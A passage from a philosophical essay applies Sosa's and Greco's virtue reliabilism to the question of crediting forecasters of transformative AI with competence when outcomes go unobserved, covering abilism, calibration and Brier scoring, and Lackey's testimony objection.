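# Competence-Based Virtue Reliabilism and Attributing Competence Without Outcome Feedback

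## What it takes for a judgment to earn credit

Competence-based virtue reliabilism is a theory of knowledge developed mainly by the philosophers Ernest Sosa and John Greco. They hold that a person knows something when they have a true belief about it and reached the truth through their own competence rather than by luck. A competence, which Greco calls an "ability", is a disposition to succeed reliably enough at a given kind of task when one tries in suitable conditions. Telling a sheep from a dog across a field and diagnosing measles are both competences. Because the definition depends on success, it is difficult to apply to judgments whose success nobody gets to check. These include some judgments about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution or greater. Governments already have to act on somebody's opinion of when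 such AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

Sosa explains the theory with an example from archery in which three arrows hit the bull's-eye. A skilled archer shoots the first on a calm day, and it flies where she aimed it. A beginner shoots the second wildly and hits by luck. The skilled archer shoots the third, and a gust blows it off target before a second gust happens to blow it back. In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) calls a shot accurate if it succeeds, adroit if it exercises competence, and apt if it succeeds because of competence. All three shots are accurate, and both of the skilled archer's shots are adroit, but only her calm-day shot is apt.

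Sosa still calls the wind-blown shot skilful because the arrow left the bow with an angle, direction and speed that would have taken it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions, though that skill doesn't explain why the arrow hit.

Sosa treats belief as an attempt of the same kind, with truth as its target, and holds that knowledge, at its basic level, is apt belief. A well-known counterpart to the wind-blown arrow appears in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2021). A man with excellent eyesight looks over a field and, fooled by a trick of the light, mistakes a dog for a sheep. There is a sheep elsewhere in the field, where he can't see it. His belief that the field contains a sheep is therefore true, and he formed it with good eyes in the ordinary way, yet hardly anyone would say he knows. Philosophers name such cases after Edmund Gettier, who showed that a true and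 competently held belief can still fall short of knowledge. On Sosa's account, the man's belief is accurate and adroit but not apt.

Greco (2004) makes the same point in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*. He argues that when people say that someone knows something, they are, in part, giving that person credit for getting it right. A person deserves credit in this sense when their success is attributable to their competence and not to luck. Greco is concerned with responsibility for the true belief, which he distinguishes from responsibility in one's conduct, so this credit isn't a reward for conscientious effort.

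Plato's example of the road to Larissa raises the question of why it matters whether a true belief is apt, since a traveller with a merely true belief about the way will get there as surely as one who knows. Sosa answers that succeeding through competence is a better performance than succeeding by luck. People who need directions have a simpler reason to care, because they can't tell in advance which of several confident guides has the true belief, but they may be able to tell which is competent.

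Probabilistic forecasts fit Sosa's scheme imperfectly. Neither rain nor sunshine can show whether a forecast of "a 70% chance of rain" was accurate. An observer can check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. About 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Because calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, establishing even accuracy, the simplest of Sosa's grades, requires a record.

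### Reliabilism and responsibilism

The theory grew out of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when the process behind it mostly produces true beliefs. Sosa moved the assessment from the process to the person. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, the idea first appeared in the last few paragraphs of a 1980 paper, where he suggested that justification belongs primarily to stable dispositions for forming beliefs, because of how well they lead to the truth, and only derivatively to the beliefs themselves. A year later he added that such a disposition need only lead to truth given the person's normal state and surroundings, an early form of his division of competence into skill, shape and situation. He introduced the archery example in 2007. Greco has stayed just as close to reliabilism, and writes that readers can take his book *Achieving Knowledge* (2010) as an extended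 defence of it.

Other virtue epistemologists start from character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, Lorraine Code objected to Sosa that a passive recorder of experience can be reliable, but only an active inquirer can be responsible or irresponsible. She called her alternative responsibilism. Its virtues are traits such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness, whereas Sosa and Greco look first to perception, memory and reasoning.

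The difference matters in practice when outcomes are slow to arrive. Anyone can check today whether a forecaster has looked for evidence against her own view and answered her critics. A virtue reliabilist will not give her credit for that alone, because an astrologer can be careful and open-minded and still make unreliable predictions. Such traits can still matter to a reliabilist. Jason Baehr has argued that courage and perseverance sometimes belong in the explanation of how a person arrived at the truth. In those cases the trait counts because it helps people get things right, so somebody has to find out whether it does so on the kind of question at hand.

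### Having a competence and attributing one

Four questions about competence are easy to confuse: what it is to have a competence, how a person acquires it, when they are exercising it, and what entitles others to say they have it.

Having a competence depends on what someone would do in the right conditions. Greco's example, according to a review of his book *Achieving Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is the baseball player Derek Jeter, who has the ability to hit because he gets a hit more often than most when he tries under the right sort of conditions. The best hitters would probably do badly in a war zone, but that doesn't mean they lack the ability.

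How Jeter acquired his competence doesn't affect whether he has it. He presumably learned by swinging at a great many balls and seeing where they went, but Sosa allows that a competence may be inborn. Having a competence is also different from using it. A doctor who settles a diagnosis by tossing a coin has a competence but isn't using it. Using a competence isn't always enough to earn credit, since the archer in the wind uses hers and gets no credit for the hit.

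Attributing a competence means claiming, on evidence, that someone has it. An archer who practises alone on an island may be superb even though nobody is entitled to say so. A string of flukes can also give spectators decent grounds for attributing a skill that the archer lacks.

The confusion causes the most trouble with outcome feedback, which means learning how the matter one judged turned out. Feedback can help people acquire a competence, and it can help others attribute one to them. If nobody ever learns whether forecasts of a certain kind came true, forecasters can't have trained on those questions, and outsiders can't rank the forecasters by their results. But the forecasters may still have the competence, because they may have acquired it on other questions.

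### Which judgments about AI get an answer

It is common to hear that forecasts about transformative AI never meet their outcomes. That is true of only some of them.

Short-run capability forecasts can be checked against outcomes. If the question is what score the best public model will reach on a named test by next June, everyone will know the answer in June. A forecaster can make dozens of forecasts like this, and observers can score them once the answers are known.

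Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive also resolve, but later dates take longer to check. Someone who expects it within two years will soon know whether they were right, while someone who expects it in 2080 is relying on others to check. Each year without transformative AI counts against the people who expected it early, but only an early arrival can count against those who expected it late. It will arrive at most once, so even a perfect forecast adds only one entry to a person's record. People may also disagree, when the time comes, about whether a system's effects are comparable to those of the industrial revolution.

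Judgments about the probability of a catastrophe are harder to check. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock 2022) describes a domain in which feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are elusive. Nobody could score forecasts of human extinction from AI if it happened, and survivors would learn almost nothing from scoring them if it didn't. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2024) cites a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster (a person selected for high accuracy on short-run questions in earlier tournaments) gave 0.38%. The experts therefore put the chance of survival at 97% and the superforecasters put it at 99.62%. If humanity is still around in 2101, that will favour the superforecasters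 by a factor of only about 1.03, which would leave the eightfold disagreement about the risk almost unchanged.

We also can't observe the outcomes of policies that nobody adopted. For example, we can't check whether a cap on the computing power used in training, had governments imposed one in 2023, would have made a serious accident less likely by now. If they had imposed it, we couldn't observe what would have happened without it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that questions about the causal impact of policies can rarely be resolved for this reason. They also warn against estimating the effect of masks by asking for the expected number of Covid deaths with a mask mandate and without one, then taking the difference. Governments are more likely to mandate masks when deaths are high, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could sensibly predict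 more deaths given a mandate. Forecasts of AI accidents given strict regulation have the same problem, since a frightening accident is one of the likelier causes of strict regulation.

### The sceptical argument

Put the theory of credit next to the missing outcomes and an argument for scepticism almost writes itself:

1. Credit for a true judgment requires a competence exercised in suitable conditions.
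2. Nobody may attribute a competence except on a record of success in such conditions, or on an adequate substitute for a record.
3. Judgments about transformative AI have neither.

So nobody can attribute a competence for these judgments. It follows from Premise 1 that if someone's prediction about AI turns out to be right, observers have no grounds for crediting that to anything but luck. This conclusion is about what observers are entitled to believe, and some forecasters may in fact be very good. But a minister choosing between 3% and 0.38% has to rely on what she has grounds to believe about the people who gave those numbers.

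Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar but narrower argument. They object to basing public policy on extinction probabilities, but not to such forecasting as an academic activity. They reason that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases of the same kind, a trusted model of how the event comes about, or, failing both, a personal track record. They think none of these works for extinction by AI, because no past event is similar enough, no theory of technological progress and governance is good enough, and a track record on other subjects doesn't transfer. They give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, which shouldn't change anyone's mind.

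Their comparison with asteroids shows what an adequate substitute might look like. No scientist has watched a civilisation-ending impact, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones, and they know enough about the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to the large ones. So on a sensible reading, premise 2 doesn't require that the event itself has happened before. An example in Sosa's *Knowing Full Well* (2010) supports this reading. A bridge may survive a storm because it is strong and well made, and not because the storm died down at the last minute. An engineer who knows the steel and the design can attribute that strength before any storm arrives. But she relies on other people's tests of such steel and such designs, and the sceptic will ask what the equivalent is for a forecaster of AI.

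One of Narayanan and Kapoor's supporting arguments is weaker than it looks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never states a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead under the logarithmic scoring rule (which penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened), and a trillion under the Brier score (which uses the squared error). They conclude that nobody could detect a systematic exaggeration of small risks. But in their set-up the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is a long shot. A test made up entirely of long shots would need far fewer forecasts. Someone who gives 1% to each of three hundred independent events, when the true chance of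 each is one in a million, should expect about three of them to happen and will almost certainly see none, which is evidence that the 1% figures are too high. However, nobody has three hundred independent questions that resemble extinction by AI, so the problem is again one of similarity.

Premise 3 is also most vulnerable on the question of similarity. As stated, it is false, because short-run capability forecasts have outcomes and the people who make them can have records. The sceptic therefore has to add that a record on those questions is no evidence of competence on the rest. This seems obvious in the alien landing case only because elections and aliens have nothing in common, whereas the same systems and trends bear on both next year's test scores and the arrival of transformative AI. Dickens (2025), in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, draws on a literature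 review by Luke Muehlhauser and reports that nobody knows whether people with short-range forecasting skill can make good long-range forecasts. So nobody, including the sceptic, can assume either that the skill carries over or that it doesn't.

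## What a competence is

Whether a forecaster's skill at short-run questions carries over to long-run ones depends partly on what a skill is. Sosa and Greco each define skill with true-or-false beliefs in mind, so their definitions must be adapted to fit a forecaster who says that the chance of a catastrophe is 3%.

### Skill, shape and situation

Sosa and Greco both treat a competence as a disposition, a property that a thing can have without showing it. A glass in a cupboard, for example, is fragile even though nobody has dropped it. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling, in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, take Sosa's full definition from his book *Judgment and Agency* (2015). By this definition, a person has a competence if they would succeed reliably enough when they tried while in the right shape and situation.

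Sosa illustrates competence with driving. A skilled driver who is asleep still has her skill, which Sosa places in her brain, nervous system and body, but she is in no shape to use it. When she is awake, sober and alert, she has both the skill and the shape, but if the road is covered in ice, she is in the wrong situation. Once the ice melts, she has all three, which Sosa calls the complete competence to drive. People don't think less of a driver for sliding on sheet ice, and Sosa leaves it to the norms of the domain to determine which road conditions count.

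This explains how two people can agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the sleeping woman "can drive". *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) distinguishes general abilities, which are what someone can do across a large range of circumstances, from specific abilities, which are what they can do in their current situation. A gymnast who is drunk or standing on a shaky boat still has the general ability to do a handstand. Sosa's "skill" roughly corresponds to the general ability, and his "complete competence" to the specific one.

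Buhr and colleagues point out that a drunk archer only has to sober up to shoot well again, whereas he needed years of training to acquire his skill. This difference is a reason to separate shape from skill, rather than say that he has lost his skill for the evening.

A simpler definition, close to one G. E. Moore suggested in 1912, is that someone has an ability when they would succeed if they tried. Vetter and Jaster call it "almost uncontroversially false". The gymnast on the boat has the general ability to do a handstand, but she would fall over if she tried one there. Other people lack an ability but would succeed if they tried. Someone whose phobia stops him from even trying to touch a spider is unable to touch one, yet if he did try, the phobia would have lifted and he would succeed. Likewise, the sleeping driver would have to be awake to try to drive, and then she would drive well,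 so the simple definition makes her as able to drive while asleep at three in the morning as at noon. Sosa avoids this by fixing the person's shape and situation before considering whether they would succeed.

The word "try" should also be read loosely. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, describes a cyclist who almost loses her balance on a wet road and keeps herself upright with a series of movements. She has no time to choose or intend any of them, but she is plainly exercising an ability. Sosa can accept this. He told Marshall (2016), in *The Virtue Epistemologists*, that some aims, such as the accuracy of eyesight, are functional rather than intentional. Judgments, including forecasts, are different because the person making one is deliberately trying to get the answer right.

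### Reliability and breadth

Competences come in degrees, but Sosa also sets a threshold. Someone whose attempts hardly ever succeed has no competence, not even a weak one. The threshold varies by task. Buhr and colleagues credit an archer with a competence if he hits the bull's-eye every second time, but a driver who got home safely only that often would have no competence to drive.

Reliability isn't enough. An archer could hit the target every time by shooting only when it was a foot away, and Sosa told Marshall that this would be "an unimpressive competence". He thinks an archer can fall short by taking shots she wouldn't make reliably enough, which lowers her reliability, or by passing up shots she would have made, which lowers her breadth.

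When we compare forecasters, we should consider breadth as well as accuracy. A forecaster could be right every time by answering only easy questions, such as whether a popular chatbot will still be on sale next week. To judge her competence, we would need to know both which questions she turned down and how she did on the ones she answered.

Sosa sets a surprisingly low bar for minimal competence. He describes a swimmer lost in the open sea who picks one of 360 directions with no information about where land is, swims straight, and reaches land. Sosa calls the guess minimally competent, because the swimmer at least didn't go round in circles, and he allows that the success is apt to some extent. Buhr and colleagues find this puzzling, since Sosa introduced aptness to exclude luck and the swimmer found land by chance. I think they are right about the choice of direction, but the swimmer also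 swam in a straight line, which took some competence. That competence helps explain why the swimmer got anywhere, but not why there was land in that direction.

### Greco's definition

Greco (2010), in *Knowledge as success from ability*, the opening chapter of *Achieving Knowledge*, follows Aristotle in supposing that the intellectual virtues are abilities. He defines an ability using possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone, and calls a world close if it differs only a little from the actual one. An ability is always an ability to get a certain result, in certain conditions, relative to an environment. A person has it if they get that result at a high rate across the close worlds in which they are in those conditions and that environment.

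The close worlds for Derek Jeter include ones where the pitch comes in an inch lower or the breeze is a little stronger, but none where he bats in a war zone. The review of Greco's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews applies the same reasoning to a person whom an evil demon deceives about everything she sees. She has the ability to form true beliefs by looking relative to an ordinary environment, but not relative to the demon's.

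Because the definition covers worlds that aren't actual, even somebody who has tried only once may have a high rate of success.

Greco also requires the disposition to be part of the person's cognitive character, which means that it must be stable and integrated with their other ways of forming beliefs. This rules out what he calls strange and fleeting processes, such as a power of clairvoyance that comes and goes. Another example, from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, is a brain lesion that causes the patient to believe that she has a brain lesion. The lesion never produces a false belief, but nobody would say that she knows about it through any ability of hers. On Greco's account, this is because the process is not integrated with the rest of her thinking. It produces a single belief, which has little to do with anything else she believes, and she would go on holding it whatever her doctors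 told her.

A harder case comes from the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who imagines that a few people from one region of Canada can tell gold-bearing rock from other rock in the dark. Kidnappers lower a man from the region into a mine and tell him to collect gold. He has no idea whether he has the ability, so he follows his hunches, and he fills his sack with nothing but gold-bearing rock. Then the shaft collapses and he never finds out how he did. The reviewer grants that a skill explains his success but doubts that he knew which rocks held gold, or that such knowledge would be worth much to someone who wanted assurance. The man's ability seems stable enough, but it is much less clear that it is integrated, since it has no connection with anything else he believes about rocks or himself. I would be more willing to say that he knew if he had worked in the mine for a year and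 learned to trust his hunches, although whether a competence needs such a history is a separate question.

Observers can check some aspects of integration, such as open-mindedness, before outcomes are known. They can see whether a forecaster revises their probability of an AI catastrophe when the evidence changes. A forecaster who never revised it would have a weaker claim to an ability in Greco's sense.

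Sosa and Greco would agree about most cases. Greco's conditions and environment cover what Sosa divides into shape and situation. Both consider what the person would do as well as what they have done, and both allow competence to come in degrees. They differ most over integration. None of Sosa's three parts rules out a permanent brain lesion as the seat of a skill, so he has to rely on the norms of the domain to exclude it. Greco doesn't separately require breadth, but his integration requirement partly covers it, since one reason the lesion doesn't count is that it only ever produces one belief.

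### Can an ability that usually fails produce knowledge?

Sosa and Greco both require reliability. In *Knowledge as Achievement, More or Less*, John Turri, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo, quotes Sosa's 2007 statement that a competence would "ensure (or make highly likely)" success in normal conditions, and Greco's 2002 phrase "reliable cognitive abilities or powers". Reliabilists usually take reliability to mean that well over half of the resulting beliefs are true. Turri thinks that knowledge doesn't require reliability.

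Turri gives two arguments in *Unreliable Knowledge*, one of which is about achievements. Ted Williams, whom Turri considers the best hitter in the history of baseball, got a hit about four times in ten in his best season. Alexander Ovechkin led the National Hockey League in goals from 2005 to 2010, scoring 269 from 2,159 shots, or about one in eight. A baby's first two steps are an achievement although the baby can't yet walk reliably. We give each of them credit because they succeeded through an ability, even though that ability usually failed. Turri sees no reason to hold knowledge to a higher standard if it is an achievement too.

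His other argument is about explanation. Suppose one hypothesis has a 49% chance of being the right explanation of some data, and each of its fifty-one rivals has a 1% chance. The first is by far the best explanation, and Turri thinks that someone who accepts it can thereby know it, if it is true. He illustrates this with the television doctor Gregory House, who usually makes two or three wrong diagnoses before the right one. Turri thinks it is obvious to viewers that House knows what the patient has when he finally gets it right.

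Turri calls the resulting view abilism, on which knowledge is true belief that manifests the person's cognitive ability, whether or not that ability is reliable.

Turri also tested whether ordinary people agree with the reliabilists. *A New Paradigm for Epistemology* reports nine experiments with 1,262 participants. In the first, people read about Alvin, who takes a series of tests of his eyesight and then reads that either 10% or 90% of his visual beliefs are true. Participants rated, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that Alvin knew this. The average was 4.86 when the figure was 10% and 5.27 when it was 90%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. I don't find this experiment very persuasive, because Alvin has to read the results with the same eyes, and participants may have assumed that he could at least read.

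The ninth experiment is better. A character called Carolyn correctly identifies the word "corn" when it flashes on a screen. She does so either by guessing or through an ability, and she is right either 30% or 90% of the time. Turri combined people's answers with their confidence to give scores from −6 (she only thinks it was "corn") to +6 (she knows). When Carolyn used an ability and was right 30% of the time, the average score was 2.38. At 90%, it was only about half a point higher. When she guessed, both averages were well below zero. So people cared a lot about whether she had used an ability and hardly at all about how good it was. This is a problem for philosophers who have claimed that reliabilism fits the ordinary use of "know", but it doesn't settle whether ordinary use is a good guide to which beliefs count as knowledge.

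### The reliabilist reply

In *Reliable Knowledge*, Dixon objects that many achievements do require reliability, as winning a darts tournament often does. So even if some achievements come from unreliable abilities, it doesn't follow that knowledge is one of them.

Dixon also has a counterexample. Ashley is a professional singer who can name a single note played on a piano almost half the time, which is far better than most people can do, and she is never off by more than a half-step. She hears a D flat and says "D flat", but nobody has told her yet that she is right. Her belief is true and manifests a real ability, so according to abilism she knows that the note is a D flat. Dixon thinks that she clearly doesn't, and that the only explanation is that her ability is unreliable. This seems right to me. Dixon says something similar about House, whose real gift is coming up with diagnoses worth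 testing. House doesn't know that a diagnosis is right until a test confirms it or the treatment works.

Meeker (2022), in *Abilism Ascendant?*, argues that some apparently unreliable abilities are reliable. In his example, people compete to find the cartoon character Waldo in crowded pictures, with ten seconds for each picture. Most competitors find him 10–20% of the time, and the winner, Amanda, finds him 40% of the time. When she fails, she has run out of time without forming a belief, and she never mistakes anyone else for Waldo. All the beliefs she does form are true, which is the kind of reliability that matters for knowledge. In Sosa's terms, her competence is reliable but not very broad.

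Meeker uses Amanda to answer the point that House is almost always right eventually. She has a better than 97% chance of finding Waldo in at least one of seven pictures, but nobody can say beforehand which one it will be. Likewise, a person who announced every January that transformative AI would arrive that year might well be right eventually, but we wouldn't say they had known it was coming that time.

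The 49% example has a simpler problem. If the doctor is asked whether the patient has the favourite disease or something else, her own evidence supports answering "something else". It would be very odd if she could know that the patient has the disease when her evidence favours the view that he doesn't.

Greco and Sosa each suggested another reply to Turri, without necessarily endorsing it: standards of reliability vary from task to task. A 40% success rate makes a basketball player a reliable three-point shooter but a poor free-throw shooter. Perhaps 40% also counts as reliable for a difficult diagnosis. Turri answers that this concedes his point, because reliabilists said that reliable abilities produce mostly true beliefs. He is right about what they said, but a reliabilist could let standards vary by task and still hold that competence has a threshold.

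### What this means for hard questions

Turri points out that many questions are open-ended, such as "when will it happen?" Suppose the best forecaster alive has to name the year transformative AI will arrive, there are thirty plausible years, and she gets questions of this sort right one time in five. She is right six times as often as she would be by chance. If competence requires being right more often than not, she isn't competent to name the year and doesn't know it even when her answer is correct, but if Turri is right, she may know it.

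I doubt that a government should care much which of these is correct. Turri makes a more useful observation about trust. If there are a hundred possible diagnoses, a random pick has a 1% chance of being right. If one diagnostician is right 30% of the time and everyone else is right less than 15% of the time, relying on her is sensible whether or not we call her reliable. But consulting her is different from believing her, and a hospital that consulted her would still want to prepare for the 70% of cases in which she is wrong.

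She can make this much easier by giving a probability, such as a 30% chance that the patient has a certain disease, instead of announcing that the patient has it. If about 30% of her top diagnoses turn out to be correct, she has a very reliable disposition to say how likely her best guess is, even though the guess itself is usually wrong. So the threshold that Turri attacks matters less for forecasters than for people who have to give a single answer.

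### Competence with probabilities

To apply Sosa's or Greco's definition to probabilities, we need to say what counts as success. One outcome can't show whether a probability was right, so success has to mean being well calibrated or scoring well over many forecasts. These two standards can rank people differently.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score in 1950. In its usual form for yes-or-no questions, we write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the forecast from it, and square the result. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain gets (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all the forecasts, and it ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

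Suppose that it rains on five days out of ten, and that three people made forecasts:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% every day | Yes | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% on five days, of which four were wet; 20% on the other five, of which one was wet | Yes | 0.16 |
| Cath | 100% on the days when Ben said 80%; 0% on the rest | No | 0.20 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless to anyone deciding which day to have a picnic. Ben is equally well calibrated and can also tell wet days from dry ones. Cath can tell them apart exactly as well as Ben, but she is overconfident, since it rained on only 80% of the days when she was certain it would. Ann does better than Cath on calibration but worse on the Brier score.

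The Brier score rewards people for stating the probability they should. If the true chance of an event is *p* and someone forecasts *q*, their expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is zero when the forecast equals the true chance, and it grows as the two move apart. The second term depends only on the event. For a fair coin toss it is 0.25, so even an ideal forecaster can't expect to do better than that. For an event with a 1% chance it is about 0.01.

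So we can't pick one Brier score and call everyone who beats it competent. A score of 0.25 is as good as anyone can expect on coin tosses and terrible on whether the sun will rise, just as the same shooting percentage can be good for three-point shots and poor for free throws. Very good scores are also easy to get when the event is unlikely. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who gave extinction a 3% chance will score 0.0009 on that question, and someone who gave it 0.38% will score about 0.00001. Both scores are excellent, but neither would show much skill.

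Philosophers have taken up the same problem in debating when credences, or degrees of belief, are justified. In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (2015), Jeff Dunn bases reliability on calibration, developing a suggestion by Frank Ramsey. He rejects the natural proposal that a reliable process is one whose credences come close to the truth, because credences, unlike yes-or-no beliefs, can come from a highly reliable process without being close to the truth. For example, a process that gives 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin couldn't be more reliable, but its credences are always halfway between truth and falsehood.

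If we defined competence by calibration alone, Ann would be as competent as Ben. Sosa's requirement of breadth suggests a way to avoid this. Ann resembles the archer who only shoots from a foot away, because she achieves perfect calibration by never making a risky forecast. A competent forecaster should be calibrated and able to tell likelier events from less likely ones.

In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (2016), Weng Hong Tang proposes that a credence is justified if it rests on some ground and roughly matches the objective probability of the event, given that the person has that ground. If Ben is 80% confident that it will rain because he sees dark clouds, his credence is justified as long as the chance of rain, given that he sees such clouds, is about 80%.

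Richard Pettigrew, in *What Is Justified Credence?* (2021), argues that Dunn and Tang count the same credences as justified, though their accounts differ. He objects that neither explains why anyone should want such credences. He proposes judging a credence by its expected epistemic value given the person's ground, where epistemic value is a matter of accuracy. The same credences are justified by this standard too. At least when accuracy is measured by the Brier score, the formula for the expected score shows why, since the forecast that matches the chance has the best expected score.

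These are theories of justified credence, but they suggest that a competence with probabilities would be a stable disposition, over a broad enough range of questions, to give probabilities that match the chances given one's evidence and to tell likelier events from less likely ones. If we follow Greco and count close possible worlds as well as the actual one, a person could have this competence even for a question that comes up only once.

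It is hard to say what the chance is. For rain, we can look at what happened on other days with similar clouds. For extinction from AI this century, we have no comparable centuries to look at, and philosophers disagree about whether one-off events like this have objective probabilities. Someone who thinks they have them could say that a forecast of 3% is right if extinction follows in about 3% of the close worlds, suitably weighted, in which people have our current evidence. A forecaster could then be competent on the question, but nobody could observe those worlds to check the forecast.

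## How a true belief is credited to a competence

Sosa and Greco agree that a person knows something only if their belief is true *because* of competence. Similarly, an archer earns no credit for a hit if one gust blows her arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa and Greco explain this "because" differently, and Greco has changed his explanation.

### Manifestation

Sosa explains how a success is credited to a competence by comparing competences with other dispositions. A glass that shatters on a stone floor manifests its fragility. If the glass were dropped into a furnace, it would melt, but so would a tough plastic cup, so the melting doesn't manifest fragility. In the same way, a success is apt only if it manifests the person's competence.

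Kelp (2013), in *Knowledge*, explains that a success can manifest a competence only if skill, shape and situation are all in place. The archer whose arrow the wind blew about had the skill and was in good shape, but the gusts made her situation unsuitable, so her hit wasn't apt. Kelp also imagines a helper with a wind machine who blows the archer's stray arrows back to the target only if she shot them competently. Her skill now explains much of her success, since a clumsy shot would have got no help. On Sosa's account the hit still isn't apt, because the winds weren't normal.

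The man who mistakes a dog for a sheep is also in an unsuitable situation, because a trick of the light fools him, but the verdict on him would be the same in good light. Suppose the light is good and he makes the sort of mistake that people with good eyes make once in a thousand times. His skill, shape and situation are all in place, and his belief is true because of a sheep he can't see. Sosa's comment on a similar case, quoted by Lackey (2008) in *Knowledge and credit*, applies here too. The man's competence helps explain why he has the belief, but it "does not in the slightest help explain its correctness". In *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology*, Kvanvig (2010) reports that Sosa denies that people in such cases have even "animal knowledge", his name for knowledge at its basic level.

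### Explanatory salience

In his earlier work, Greco held that a person knows something when their ability is a salient part of the causal explanation of why they have a true belief. Every event has many causes, and people pick out a few of them as important. In *Virtue Epistemology and Explanatory Salience*, Gardiner says that people tend to pick out causes that are unusual or that they can control. They blame a factory fire on a spark and not on the oxygen in the air. In a laboratory that normally excludes oxygen, they would blame the oxygen. After a car crash, a traffic officer, who can control speeding, may blame that, while a road planner blames the design of the road.

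Greco thinks that a person's ability is salient by default when they believe something true, because we depend on each other for information and want to know who is reliable. An abnormal factor can override this default. Two gusts that happen to cancel out are abnormal, so they explain the archer's hit better than her skill does. Bernecker (2023) explains in *Greco's explanatory salience contextualism revisited* that the abnormal factor in the sheep case is the surprising presence of a real sheep elsewhere in the field.

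Greco's account gives the same verdicts as Sosa's, but it makes credit depend on who is asking. The officer and the planner can both be right about the cause of the crash, and Greco accepts that whether someone "knows" also varies with context. An employer choosing between forecasters might attribute a correct forecast to the forecaster's ability, while a statistician might attribute it to an unusually good set of data. It would be odd if the forecaster earned credit in one conversation but not in the other.

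Gardiner also argues that a person can know something without their ability being salient, and that their ability can be salient when they don't know. Martin, an average student, types 13 × 13 into a calculator and gets 169. He knows the answer, but his ability isn't salient because almost anyone could have done the same. Maud, an expert mathematician, works alone for months and finds the correct solution to a hard problem. Her ability is very salient, but she arguably doesn't know that the solution is correct until somebody has checked it. As more colleagues check it, her claim to know becomes stronger and her ability becomes less salient, because somebody would have noticed if she had been wrong.

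### A stranger's directions

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raised the best-known objection to the view that people deserve credit for what they know. In her example, Morris arrives at a railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who has lived in the city all her life, tells him that it is two blocks east, and he believes her. Lackey thinks that Morris now knows where the tower is but deserves little credit for being right, because the passer-by's knowledge of Chicago almost entirely explains why he is right.

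She presents this as a dilemma. If credit requires a large contribution from the person's own abilities, Morris doesn't get any. If a small contribution is enough, people in Gettier cases get credit too, because they also use their abilities.

Wayne Riggs, in *Two problems of easy credit*, denies that Morris knows, because he thinks believing a stranger picked at random is terrible practice. Lackey replies that Morris isn't that credulous, since he wouldn't have believed a drunk, or someone who told him the tower was in France. She adds that if Morris doesn't know, then we don't know most of what strangers tell us either. For example, if the woman in the next seat on a plane says her name is Amanda and she is a nurse, we can't tell whether she is lying.

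Greco's first reply, in 2007, was that Morris succeeds through an ability to tell good sources from bad ones. He also argued that credit for a success gained with other people is "not swamped by the able performance of others", as long as one's own abilities are appropriately involved. Lackey asks which ability Greco means. Morris can avoid toddlers and drunks, but this hardly explains how he got the tower's exact location. An ability to tell well-informed adults from confident but mistaken ones would explain it, but Morris doesn't have that ability.

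Sosa replies that partial credit is enough. A quarterback who throws a touchdown pass deserves credit for it even though a teammate had to catch the ball. Likewise, someone who accepts testimony exercises a competence that is part of a social group's larger competence. Lackey thinks Morris is more like a quarterback who knows only that he shouldn't throw to the other team or into the crowd, and whose pass happens to reach a well-placed teammate.

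She also argues that partial credit lets Gettier cases back in. Isabella spends three days on a long mathematical proof. Her roommate Catherine secretly removes a negation sign from it one night and adds another the next night. The two changes cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. Her careful work is part of why she got it right, so she seems to deserve partial credit, but she doesn't know that the conclusion is true.

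Sosa has a good answer to this, because Catherine's two jokes are like the two gusts of wind. The archer contributed a lot to her hit, since a wild shot would have missed. Sosa still denies that the hit was apt, because her situation was unsuitable, and he can say the same about Isabella, whose roommate was tampering with her work. But Morris's situation was suitable, because most people near the station could have told him the way.

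Kelp uses a similar comparison to defend Sosa. Elmo reads the temperature from a broken thermometer, which a hidden helper sets correctly whenever Elmo looks at it. Elmo contributes about as much as someone who asks for directions. He consults a thermometer rather than a lamp-post, and he wouldn't have believed a reading of minus twenty. Yet he doesn't know the temperature, and Sosa can explain this by saying that a broken thermometer makes the situation unsuitable. So a small contribution can be enough for credit if the situation is suitable. The drawback is that this answer depends heavily on which situations count as suitable.

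### What Greco changed in 2012

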